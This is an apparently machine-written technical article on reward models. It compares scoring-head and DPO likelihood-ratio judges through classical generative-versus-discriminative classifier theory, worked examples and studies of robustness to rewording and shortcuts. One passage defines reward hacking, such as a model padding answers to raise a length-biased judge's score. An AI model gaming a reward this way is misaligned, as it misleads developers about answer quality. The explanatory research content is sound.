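# Generative scoring and surface features in learned preference judges

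## How a scoring head and a likelihood ratio turn preferences into rewards

A reward model is an automatic judge of text. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for better answers. Developers use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several sampled answers, and to filter training data. Most reward models are language models that have been further trained on preference data. Each record in this data contains a prompt, two answers, and which of the two a person (or another model) preferred.

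Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used very simple preference pairs in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Each prompt asks a language model whether it agrees with a statement, and the preferred answer always expresses agreement. The chosen answer might be "A truthful reply is yes" and the rejected one "My judgement: no". A judge that has learned to prefer agreement should also rank "My response would be certainly" above "I lean toward nope", since only the wording has changed.

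A language model can serve as this judge in two ways. Developers can attach a small scoring head, a single layer that outputs a number. This number is the scoring-head reward, and papers call such a judge an explicit reward model. Developers can instead attach nothing and divide the probability that the trained model gives the answer by the probability that a fixed reference model, usually the same model before training, gives it. The scaled logarithm of that ratio is the likelihood-ratio reward, and papers call this judge an implicit reward model. Both judges can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. Razin and colleagues write that the two "differ only in how the reward is computed", yet they found the likelihood-ratio judge less robust to rewording.

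### Tokens, probabilities and representations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the start of an answer, the network turns everything so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation $h$. A matrix of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary then converts $h$ into a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these next-token probabilities:

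$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_k$ its $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it. Two answers with the same meaning can have very different probabilities, because the product depends on the exact words. Their hidden representations may still be close together, because these lists of numbers encode much of a text's meaning.

### The Bradley-Terry loss and the scoring head

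Both judges learn from pairs through a model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that the chosen answer $y^+$ beats the rejected answer $y^-$ as a function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 for the chosen answer gives about 0.88. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the training pairs:

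$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{average of } \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 for a pair with a gap of 2 in the right direction, 0.69 for a tie, and 2.13 for a gap of 2 in the wrong direction. Each training step pushes the two rewards apart with a strength that depends on $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, so the push is strong when the judge ranks the pair incorrectly and weak when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide gap.

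*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It also proves that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, because the quantity appears in both rewards and cancels. A reward is therefore meaningful only relative to other rewards for the same prompt. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of reward models for summaries, used this freedom to set the average score of its reference summaries to zero after training.

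For the scoring head, developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and put a single vector of weights $u$ in its place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this as the standard design, in sizes from 350 million parameters to 70 billion. The reward is the inner product of $u$ with the hidden representation at the end of the answer:

$$r_{\text{head}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle = \sum_{d} u_d \, h_d$$

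The vector $u$ typically starts as random numbers, and training usually adjusts the rest of the network along with it. The words of an answer affect the score only through $h_{x,y}$, so two phrasings with the same representation get the same reward. If the representation encodes length or the presence of bullet points, $u$ can put weight on those features.

### Deriving the likelihood-ratio reward

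The second kind of reward comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of the same name (DPO). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first fit a scoring-head reward model, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO merges the stages by using a closed-form solution to the second.

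That second stage looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from $\pi$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same answers, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

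Both terms are averages over answers from $\pi$, so they combine into one. Some rearranging turns the whole objective into

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal model. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model.

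Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. The trick is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The awkward term now depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry loss, where one reward is subtracted from the other, it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can supply. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and minimises

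$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the reward

$$r_{\text{ratio}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training thus produces both a language model and a judge. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that log ratios can express the preferences implied by any reward function. Subtracting $\beta \ln Z(x)$ from the reward function leaves those preferences unchanged and turns it into a log ratio of two models. Any weakness in likelihood-ratio judges must therefore come from something other than a limit on which preferences log ratios can express.

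The proof assumes a model that can represent every distribution over answers, which ensures that training can reach the optimal model $\pi^*$. Real networks have far too few parameters for this. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Its model has one adjustable parameter and can make the first answer more probable only by making the second less probable. If most of the data compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, and the resulting reward ranks the best answer below the runner-up, even with unlimited clean data. A finite network with a scoring head cannot express every reward function either, so the example limits what the derivation guarantees but does not by itself favour the scoring-head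 judge.

The ratio also measures a gain over the reference model, so an answer can have a high ratio and still be improbable. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.20, and training moves these to 0.04 and 0.10. The chosen answer now has the higher reward, $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$ against $0.1 \times \ln 0.5 \approx -0.07$. The model ranks the pair correctly but is still more likely to generate the rejected answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO training can get stuck in this state when the reference model strongly disfavors the preferred answers. This matters much less when the trained model is used to rank answers than when it is used to write them.

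### A sum over tokens

Because the probability of an answer is a product over tokens, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

$$r_{\text{ratio}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_{k} \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Each token adds a term to the sum, positive if training made that token more likely at that position and negative if less likely. A longer answer has more terms, which can raise or lower the total. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, scores DPO-trained models with this sum but omits $\beta$, since multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change their order.

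Small invented numbers show how differently the two judges treat one answer. Take "A truthful reply is yes", count each word as a token, and suppose the two models assign these probabilities:

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| truthful | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| reply | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| yes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

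The log ratios add up to 2.08, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the likelihood-ratio reward is 0.21. Two thirds of it comes from "A" and "truthful", which have nothing to do with agreeing. For the rejected answer, "My judgement: no", suppose training halved the probabilities of "My" and "no" and left the other tokens unchanged. Its reward is then $0.1 \times (-1.39) \approx -0.14$. The gap of 0.35 corresponds to a preference probability of 0.59, so the judge ranks the pair correctly.

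For the scoring head, suppose that the hidden representation has just three numbers (real ones have thousands) and that training has produced $u = (0.5, -1, 2)$. If the network represents the prompt with the chosen answer as $(1, 0.2, 0.4)$, the reward is $0.5 - 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.1$. If it represents the prompt with the rejected answer as $(0.8, 0.6, -0.1)$, the reward is $0.4 - 0.6 - 0.2 = -0.4$. The gap of 1.5 gives a preference probability of 0.82, which is larger than 0.59 only because of the numbers invented for these examples.

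Suppose we reword the chosen answer as "My response would be certainly". The probability of a first token depends only on the prompt, so the term for "My" is the same here as in the rejected answer. The paraphrase therefore starts 0.07 behind, whatever follows, and it gets none of the gains from "truthful" and "yes" because it contains neither word. The scoring head has no term for "My". If the network represents the paraphrase similarly to the original, for example as $(0.9, 0.1, 0.4)$, the reward is 1.15, almost unchanged. The scoring head would not have this advantage if the network represented the two phrasings very differently.

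The reward is a sum over tokens, and its terms can reflect content as well as style. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, trained a model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts and examined each token's reward. One post concerned a job offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer became $250,000 and the position a management one, then coloured every token by its reward. The false details stood out, and the values of the other tokens hardly moved. This is a qualitative look at a few examples, but it is enough to show that the terms can track content. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO models became better at telling correct database queries from incorrect ones when the answers in their training data included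 step-by-step reasoning. What the training answers spell out seems to affect what the ratio can detect.

### Terms for comparing the judges

A surface feature is a property of wording, length or format that can change while the meaning and quality of an answer stay the same. *SteerRM* (2026), a study of how to remove such biases from reward models, lists length, verbosity, politeness and formatting among the attributes that mislead them. Human ratings already vary with some of these features. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared ratings of answers to the same prompt and found that an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, and the same increase in lists and headings with 1.93 more. These are associations, and in real data length is often partly a surface feature and partly a sign of quality, because a longer answer sometimes is better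 for covering more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a case in which attempts to break the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Rewording is an easier test, because the experimenter can hold the meaning fixed.

Researchers usually report ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the judge scores the preferred answer higher, with ties counting as half. A likelihood-ratio judge has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 before training, since $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are then the same model and every reward is zero. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores, so in the example above both judges are counted as fully correct on the original pair.

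A judge that is highly accurate on familiar data may do worse when the data change. In a token-level shift, the answers keep their meaning but change their words. For example, Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers in a set of chat preferences or translated them into French and Spanish. In a domain shift, the task itself changes, for instance from chat to mathematics or code. Each shift needs its own measurement, because a judge that relies on particular words could fail on a paraphrase and still do well on a new subject.

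A judge's errors do more harm once someone optimises against it, because optimisation can lead to reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising a learned reward without raising the quality that its developers wanted to measure. For example, if a judge favours long answers, a language model trained on its scores can raise its reward by padding.

Statisticians have long distinguished generative from discriminative classifiers, and the distinction bears on a score computed from a text generator's probabilities. A generative classifier models the inputs in each class, such as the words in spam and in ordinary mail, then picks a class with Bayes' rule, which combines how probable the input is under each class with how common the class is. A discriminative classifier learns to predict the label without modeling the inputs, using only what separates spam from ordinary mail.

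## What classifier theory says about learning speed, final error and wrong assumptions

A generative classifier can be more accurate than a discriminative one when training data is scarce. In the analysis by Ng and Jordan (2001), *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, the generative classifier usually has a higher final error rate but may reach it after far fewer examples. They argued that the prevailing preference for discriminative classifiers overlooks this difference in learning speed. That preference rests on the fact that a discriminative classifier has less to learn. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised solving the classification problem directly rather than solving a harder problem first.

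### One family of models, two fitting criteria

Ng and Jordan wanted to compare classifiers that differ in as little as possible, so they defined a generative-discriminative pair. They start with one parametric family of models $p(x,y)$ for the input $x$ and the label $y$. The generative member of the pair uses the parameters that maximise the joint likelihood of inputs and labels, the sum of $\ln p(x,y)$ over the training data. The discriminative member uses the parameters that maximise the sum of $\ln p(y \mid x)$, or those that minimise the number of training errors. Only the fitting criterion separates them. (The two preference judges, by contrast, share a fitting criterion.)

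Their main example is naive Bayes and logistic regression. Suppose an email has $n$ yes-or-no features, each recording whether a certain word occurs. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so it can multiply their probabilities. In logarithms its score is

$$s_{\text{NB}}(x) = \ln\frac{p(y=1)}{p(y=0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p(x_i \mid y=1)}{p(x_i \mid y=0)}$$

and it picks class 1 when the score is positive. Fitting takes nothing more than counting. The estimate of $p(x_i = 1 \mid y = 1)$ is the share of class 1 emails that contain word $i$, usually with a small constant added to the counts so that no probability is zero. Logistic regression uses the score $\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and fits all the weights together.

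The naive Bayes score is also linear in the features, because each term has one value when the word occurs and another when it does not. Both methods therefore choose from the same set of linear classifiers. With unlimited data, logistic regression reaches the lowest error that any linear classifier can achieve, so the asymptotic error of naive Bayes is at least as high.

This argument is about a version of logistic regression that minimises the number of misclassified examples. In practice, software instead maximises the conditional likelihood, which is much easier to compute, and Ng and Jordan acknowledge that their formal analysis doesn't cover this method. If no linear score matches the true label probabilities, the weights with the highest conditional likelihood may misclassify somewhat more examples than the best linear classifier.

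### Why naive Bayes can learn from fewer examples

For logistic regression, Ng and Jordan use a standard bound. After $m$ training examples, its error exceeds its asymptotic error by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}\ln\frac{m}{n}}$$

up to a constant factor. The bound depends only on the ratio of examples to features, so ten times as many features call for about ten times as many examples. In the worst case no method that searches all linear classifiers can do with fewer.

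Naive Bayes estimates each probability separately. If a class has $k$ training emails, the share that contain a given word differs from the true probability by more than $\epsilon$ with a chance of at most $2e^{-2\epsilon^2 k}$. There are $2n$ such probabilities, one for each word in each class. The chance that any of them is off by more than $\epsilon$ is then at most $4n e^{-2\epsilon^2 k}$, and keeping this below a small number $\delta$ requires

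$$k = \frac{\ln(4n/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

emails in each class. For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that makes about 1,800 emails per class with 100 features and about 2,700 with 10,000 features. A hundredfold increase in features thus calls for only half as many examples again, because the number of features enters through its logarithm. Logistic regression has no such shortcut, since the best weight for one word depends on the weights of all the others.

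Accurate parameters do not yet guarantee accurate predictions. The score is a sum of about $n$ terms, and many small errors can add up to a large one. If every term is off by at most $\tau$, the total can be off by about $\tau n$, enough to reverse any decision where the fully trained classifier's score was closer to zero than that. Ng and Jordan define $G(\tau)$ as the probability of drawing an example that the fully trained naive Bayes classifier gets right by a margin of less than $\tau n$. They prove that, with high probability,

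$$\text{error after } m \text{ examples} \;\le\; \text{asymptotic error} + G\!\left(c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{m}}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. About $\ln n$ examples are enough only if $G$ is small when $\tau$ is small, which means that few examples may lie close to the decision boundary.

The features determine whether this condition holds. If a fixed share of the words differ in frequency between the classes, the average score grows in proportion to $n$, so a typical email lies further from the boundary as features are added. The scores must also stay close to their average. If the features are independent within each class, the spread of the scores grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, and the probability of a score near zero falls exponentially with $n$. But the spread can grow as fast as the average when they are strongly correlated, and the guarantee may then fail. Words in a text often are strongly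 correlated, so the condition is less safe to assume for language than for independent measurements.

Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 datasets from a public repository, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones. The tasks included recognising handwritten digits and predicting whether house prices were above the median. For each training size, they averaged the test error over 1,000 random splits of the data. Naive Bayes usually did better with small training sets, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the sets grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on datasets that Ng and Jordan considered too small for it to do so.

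*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) removed two restrictions from the theory. Its proof covers any fixed number of classes, and it covers logistic regression trained on the logistic loss that practitioners minimise. Because a low logistic loss is not the same as a low error rate, the proof uses a bound to relate them. In the simplest case, the excess error rate is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss, so a loss within 0.02 of its minimum guarantees an error rate within 20 percentage points of its minimum. The bound is loose, but it tightens as the loss falls. The proof also assumes that some linear classifier comes close to the best possible logistic loss. Under these conditions, naive Bayes still needs about $\ln n$ examples and logistic regression about $n$, as in the old result.

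They then tested both methods on representations from seven pretrained vision models. They froze the models' parameters and trained the two linear classifiers on their representations of images from datasets with 10 and 100 classes. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. It was the more accurate classifier at small training sizes in only about half of them, mostly where the vision model had learned from labelled or captioned images. A classifier that learns faster may therefore not be more accurate even early on, because the final error it quickly approaches can be too high. Training these classifiers resembles training a scoring head, except that the rest of the network stays frozen.

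### Is it the fitting criterion or the independence assumption?

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated Ng and Jordan's experiments on the same 15 datasets and found weaker evidence for the two regimes than Ng and Jordan had suggested. The two regimes appeared in all eight datasets with continuous features but in only three of the seven with discrete features.

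Xue and Titterington also questioned the comparison of naive Bayes with logistic regression. Naive Bayes assumes that features are independent within each class and logistic regression does not, so a difference between them might come from that assumption and have little to do with generative fitting itself. For continuous features, an alternative is linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a normal distribution. With a full covariance matrix, it allows for correlations between features and its decision rule is still linear. Xue and Titterington found that this version beat logistic regression on small training sets and performed about as well on large ones. They counted two regimes in six of the eight continuous datasets.

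Ng and Jordan's paper supports part of this objection. They discuss a 1975 analysis in which the statistician Bradley Efron found only a modest difference in efficiency between logistic regression and discriminant analysis with a full covariance matrix. One reason they give is that such a matrix cannot be inverted until there are about as many examples as features. The logarithmic learning speed thus depends on a model simple enough to estimate one feature at a time.

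Xue and Titterington's simulations suggest that wrong assumptions affect which method does better. They generated 16 datasets from four types of distribution, each dataset with two features and 1,000 points. When the data fitted the assumptions of discriminant analysis, the generative method, it did best at every training size they tried. When the data came from skewed, heavy-tailed distributions, logistic regression generally did better, especially with more data, and there was no convincing sign that discriminant analysis learned faster. Logistic regression seems to overtake discriminant analysis only when the assumptions are accurate enough to help with little data but wrong enough to reduce accuracy with more.

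These simulations are a poor test of learning speed, since $n$ and $\ln n$ hardly differ with only two features. They are better evidence about misspecification, where no setting of a model's parameters matches the true distribution. Xue and Titterington suggest that misspecification may account for some of the speed. Ignoring correlations leaves fewer quantities to estimate, which makes the estimates vary less but biases them. Xue and Titterington conclude that there is no general rule for choosing the better method, and that the choice depends on whether one has more confidence in a model of $p(x,y)$ or of $p(y \mid x)$.

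### What modelling the inputs gains and costs

In *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, Liang and Jordan (2008) studied the fitting criterion in a broad class of models, including models with dependent features. They measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct label. They split the excess loss into approximation error, which remains with unlimited training data, and estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample.

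When the model family contains the true distribution, both criteria have zero approximation error, and generative fitting has lower or equal estimation error. This is because generative fitting also uses the information that the inputs carry about the parameters, while discriminative fitting uses only how labels vary for a given input. In an example with one binary input, one binary label and two parameters, Liang and Jordan calculate an average excess loss of about $0.75/m$ for generative fitting and $1/m$ for discriminative fitting, so the discriminative method would need a third more data to reach the same loss.

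The advantage reverses when the model family does not contain the true distribution. Discriminative fitting then has the lower approximation error because it maximises the quantity used in the test, so with enough data it finds the best label predictor in the family. Generative fitting finds the parameters that best describe inputs and labels together, and these may predict the labels less well.

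Misspecification also slows generative learning. Discriminative fitting settles at a minimum of the test loss, where the loss is nearly flat, so small errors in the parameters do little harm. Generative fitting generally settles where the loss slopes, so the same errors matter more. As a result, the estimation error shrinks like $1/m$ for the discriminative method and typically like $1/\sqrt{m}$ for the generative one. With four times as much data, the discriminative error falls to a quarter of its size, while the generative error typically falls only to half.

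Liang and Jordan checked this on part-of-speech tagging, where a program labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Their model assumes that each tag depends directly on the neighbouring tags and each word depends only on its own tag. These assumptions are clearly wrong for English. They fitted the model both ways to 38,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Discriminative fitting gave 95.6% accuracy on test words and generative fitting gave 93.5%. They then sampled artificial sentences from the fitted generative model, so that its assumptions were true by construction, and fitted the model both ways again to 1,000 of these. This time generative fitting did better, with 89.8% against 87.9%.

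The theory predicts this reversal, but the artificial training set was also much smaller than the real one, and small training sets favour generative fitting anyway. Liang and Jordan isolated the cause better in a separate simulation. They kept the sample at 20,000 examples in a model with four binary variables and gradually strengthened a dependence that the fitted model left out. The loss rose for every method, most steeply for generative fitting.

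These results have two limitations when applied to language models. First, the theory describes what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, where even a tiny misspecification eventually determines which method does better. Liang and Jordan expect a generative method with only slightly wrong assumptions to keep its advantage at moderate sample sizes. Second, they point out that Ng and Jordan's proof of fast learning relies on a special property of naive Bayes, which splits into separate problems that can be solved by counting. A language model shares its parameters across all tokens and learns them together, so the $\ln n$ result does not carry over. The trade-off between steadier estimates and sensitivity to wrong assumptions is more general, although Liang and Jordan prove it for a class of models much simpler than neural networks.

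### Counting one cue three times

An invented example shows how a wrong assumption can make a classifier rely on wording. Suppose a classifier must tell good answers from bad ones, and the two are equally common. A core feature, such as whether the final result checks out, indicates the correct label 80% of the time. A lexical cue, a confident tone, indicates it 70% of the time. Three features record this cue, one each for the words "certainly", "clearly" and "definitely", and in these data the words always occur together or not at all. Within each class, the cue and the core feature are independent.

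Naive Bayes gives the core feature a log ratio of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$ and each of the three words $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$. It treats the words as separate evidence and adds their log ratios to get $3 \times 0.847 = 2.54$, so it follows the tone whenever the tone and the core feature disagree. Logistic regression can learn to give the three words a combined weight of only 0.847, for instance by giving each a third of that, and it then follows the core feature.

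| Core feature | Lexical cue | Share of cases | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 56% | right | right |
| right | wrong | 24% | wrong | right |
| wrong | right | 14% | right | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 6% | wrong | wrong |
| **Total error** | | | **30%** | **20%** |

More data would not help naive Bayes, because these are already its asymptotic error and exact parameters. Every individual probability in the model is correct, and only the assumption that the words are independent is wrong. If the cue appeared just once, naive Bayes would also err 20% of the time, but two copies have a combined weight of $2 \times 0.847 = 1.69$, which is enough to outweigh the core feature.

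Double counting also makes the classifier overconfident. When the tone and the core feature disagree, naive Bayes gives a probability of 0.76 to the label that the tone indicates, but that label is correct in 14 of every 38 such cases, a probability of 0.37.

In *Discriminative classification with generative features*, Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025) describe naive Bayes as a sum of log ratios in which every weight equals one. Their method, Smart Bayes, keeps the log ratios but learns the weights with logistic regression. If the same feature appears three times, for example, the method could give each copy a weight of one third, which restores the correct total. On seven real datasets, six of them from Ng and Jordan's study, Smart Bayes beat both naive Bayes and ordinary logistic regression in several cases, generally with larger training sets. Features from a generative model can therefore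 be useful even when weighting them equally is a mistake.

An autoregressive language model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it, need not count the cue three times. Suppose such a model learns the text of each class. By the chain rule of probability, the log ratio for a whole text is

$$\ln\frac{p(x \mid y=1)}{p(x \mid y=0)} = \sum_{k} \ln\frac{p(x_k \mid x_{<k},\, y=1)}{p(x_k \mid x_{<k},\, y=0)}$$

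This looks like the naive Bayes sum, but each term is conditioned on the earlier tokens. After "certainly", the model can assign "clearly" and "definitely" a probability of one in both classes. Each then adds $\ln(1/1) = 0$, so the cue contributes 0.847 in total. A well-fitted model ranks the core feature above the tone, as logistic regression does.

The correction depends on how well the model fits the data. If the model gives each repeated word a probability of 0.9 in the class where the confident tone is common but only 0.6 in the other class, each repetition adds $\ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41$, the cue's total rises to 1.66, and the tone outweighs the core feature again. Real texts repeat cues less exactly, through synonyms, headings and a steady style, so a model has to learn many partial dependencies. The likelihood-ratio reward is also a sum over tokens, but DPO fits it to preference labels,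 not to the text of each class.

### Two regimes in transformer text classifiers

Naive Bayes is a very weak model of text, so its failures may not carry over to transformers, the networks behind current language models. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared transformer classifiers on nine text datasets, including film reviews, news topics and hate speech. They trained networks with 1, 6 and 12 layers on training sets ranging from 128 examples to the full data, with three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 2,835 runs. They scored them by weighted F1, an accuracy measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

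They tested five types of classifier:

- An encoder reads the whole text and predicts the label from its representation. This is the discriminative method.
- An autoregressive classifier puts the label before the text. At test time it tries every label and picks the one under which the text is most probable.
- An autoregressive variant puts the label after the text and predicts it as the next token.
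- A masked language model learns to fill in hidden tokens, and at test time it fills in a hidden label.
- A diffusion model learns to restore text from which a varying share of tokens has been hidden, and it also fills in the label.

Kasa and colleagues call both the masked model and the variant with the label at the end pseudo-generative, because neither directly models the text given the label.

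Whether the two regimes appeared depended on the size of the network. With one layer, every method was close to chance when data were scarce, and only the encoder kept improving as data grew, so the generative methods had no early lead. With six layers, the diffusion model did best on small training sets in all nine datasets and the encoder overtook it on larger ones, as Ng and Jordan's account predicts. With 12 layers, the autoregressive and diffusion models beat the encoder on small training sets, and their lead shrank as data grew. However, the masked model did best on large training sets, ahead of the encoder.

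Kasa and colleagues attribute the masked model's success to learning to predict text alongside the labels. That is plausible, but the training schedules also differed. The encoder trained for 30 passes over the data, the masked model for 200, and the autoregressive models for up to 100 with early stopping. The experiment therefore compares whole training recipes and does not isolate the fitting criterion as strictly as Ng and Jordan's definition requires.

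The autoregressive classifier generally did better on small training sets when the label came first and on large ones when it came last. This resembles the classical pattern. The two versions shared an architecture, so they make a closer comparison than the autoregressive model and the encoder do.

Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts, either dropping random tokens or replacing them with random ones. For models trained on the full data, they measured the share of tokens they had to damage before F1 fell by 10%, averaged over the datasets. A higher share means a more robust classifier.

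| Classifier | Dropped, 6 layers | Dropped, 12 layers | Replaced, 6 layers | Replaced, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 47.8% | 51.1% | 37.8% | 32.2% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 46.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Autoregressive, label last | 51.1% | 46.7% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Masked | 46.7% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 53.3% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 35.6% |

The autoregressive classifier with the label first was less robust than the encoder in all four tests. The gap was widest for dropped tokens at 12 layers, where the autoregressive classifier reached the 10% loss with 37.8% of tokens dropped and the encoder with 51.1%. But the diffusion model, which is also generative, was the most robust in three of the four tests. Kasa and colleagues suggest that it benefits from having learned to restore damaged text. The results are therefore stronger evidence against scoring a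 text token by token from left to right than against generative classifiers as a group.

Randomly damaging text is also only a rough substitute for rewording it. Dropping half the words of a review removes much of its meaning, whereas a paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the words, so a classifier could handle one well and the other badly. Experiments on spurious features have found generative classifiers more robust than discriminative ones. Kasa and colleagues did not test what happens when the kind of data changes.

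They also trained every model from scratch to keep the effects of pretraining out of the comparison. Preference judges, however, start from language models pretrained on enormous amounts of text. Such a model should be much better at predicting repeated wording, which would reduce double counting, but a scoring head on the same pretrained network benefits too.

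## When generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

Kasa and colleagues use damaged texts to test how classifiers cope with missing or random words, but a classifier can also fail by relying on the wrong words. It takes a shortcut when it uses a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. For instance, a toxicity classifier can learn to flag comments just for mentioning a particular demographic group. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that modelling the whole input protects against shortcuts.

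Researchers usually detect shortcuts by dividing the test data into majority groups, where the spurious feature points to the correct label, and minority groups, where it points to the wrong one. Minority examples are rare, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut can still have high average accuracy. Its errors show up in worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group.

### Scoring a text once for each class

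For text, Li and colleagues use an autoregressive classifier. They replace the usual start-of-sequence token with a class token, one for toxic comments and another for non-toxic ones. To classify a new comment, they run the model once with each class token and choose the class that makes the words more probable. A task with 60 classes therefore needs 60 passes, whereas a discriminative classifier needs one.

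They attribute this method's robustness to what happens during training. Suppose a shortcut gives the correct label in 90% of the examples. A discriminative classifier can quickly learn to predict those labels with high confidence. As with the Bradley-Terry loss, the push from an example shrinks as confidence grows, and at a probability of 0.99 only a hundredth of it remains. The classifier then learns little more from the examples where the shortcut works, including what the core feature looks like, and it can memorise the few where the shortcut fails. A generative classifier keeps learning for longer because it must predict every word and can always raise the likelihood of a text a little further.

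To check this, Li and colleagues compared gradient sizes on majority examples and on a minority group, toxic comments about Black people. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished, while the gradient from minority examples started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the two gradients stayed similar and rose slightly. This confirms that the generative model keeps learning, but much of what it learns may be irrelevant to the label, since predicting the word after "of" yields a gradient whether or not the comment is toxic.

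### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on four image datasets and one text dataset. Waterbirds contains photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, mostly on matching backgrounds. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. Camelyon has tissue images from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing. FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years. The text dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled for toxicity.

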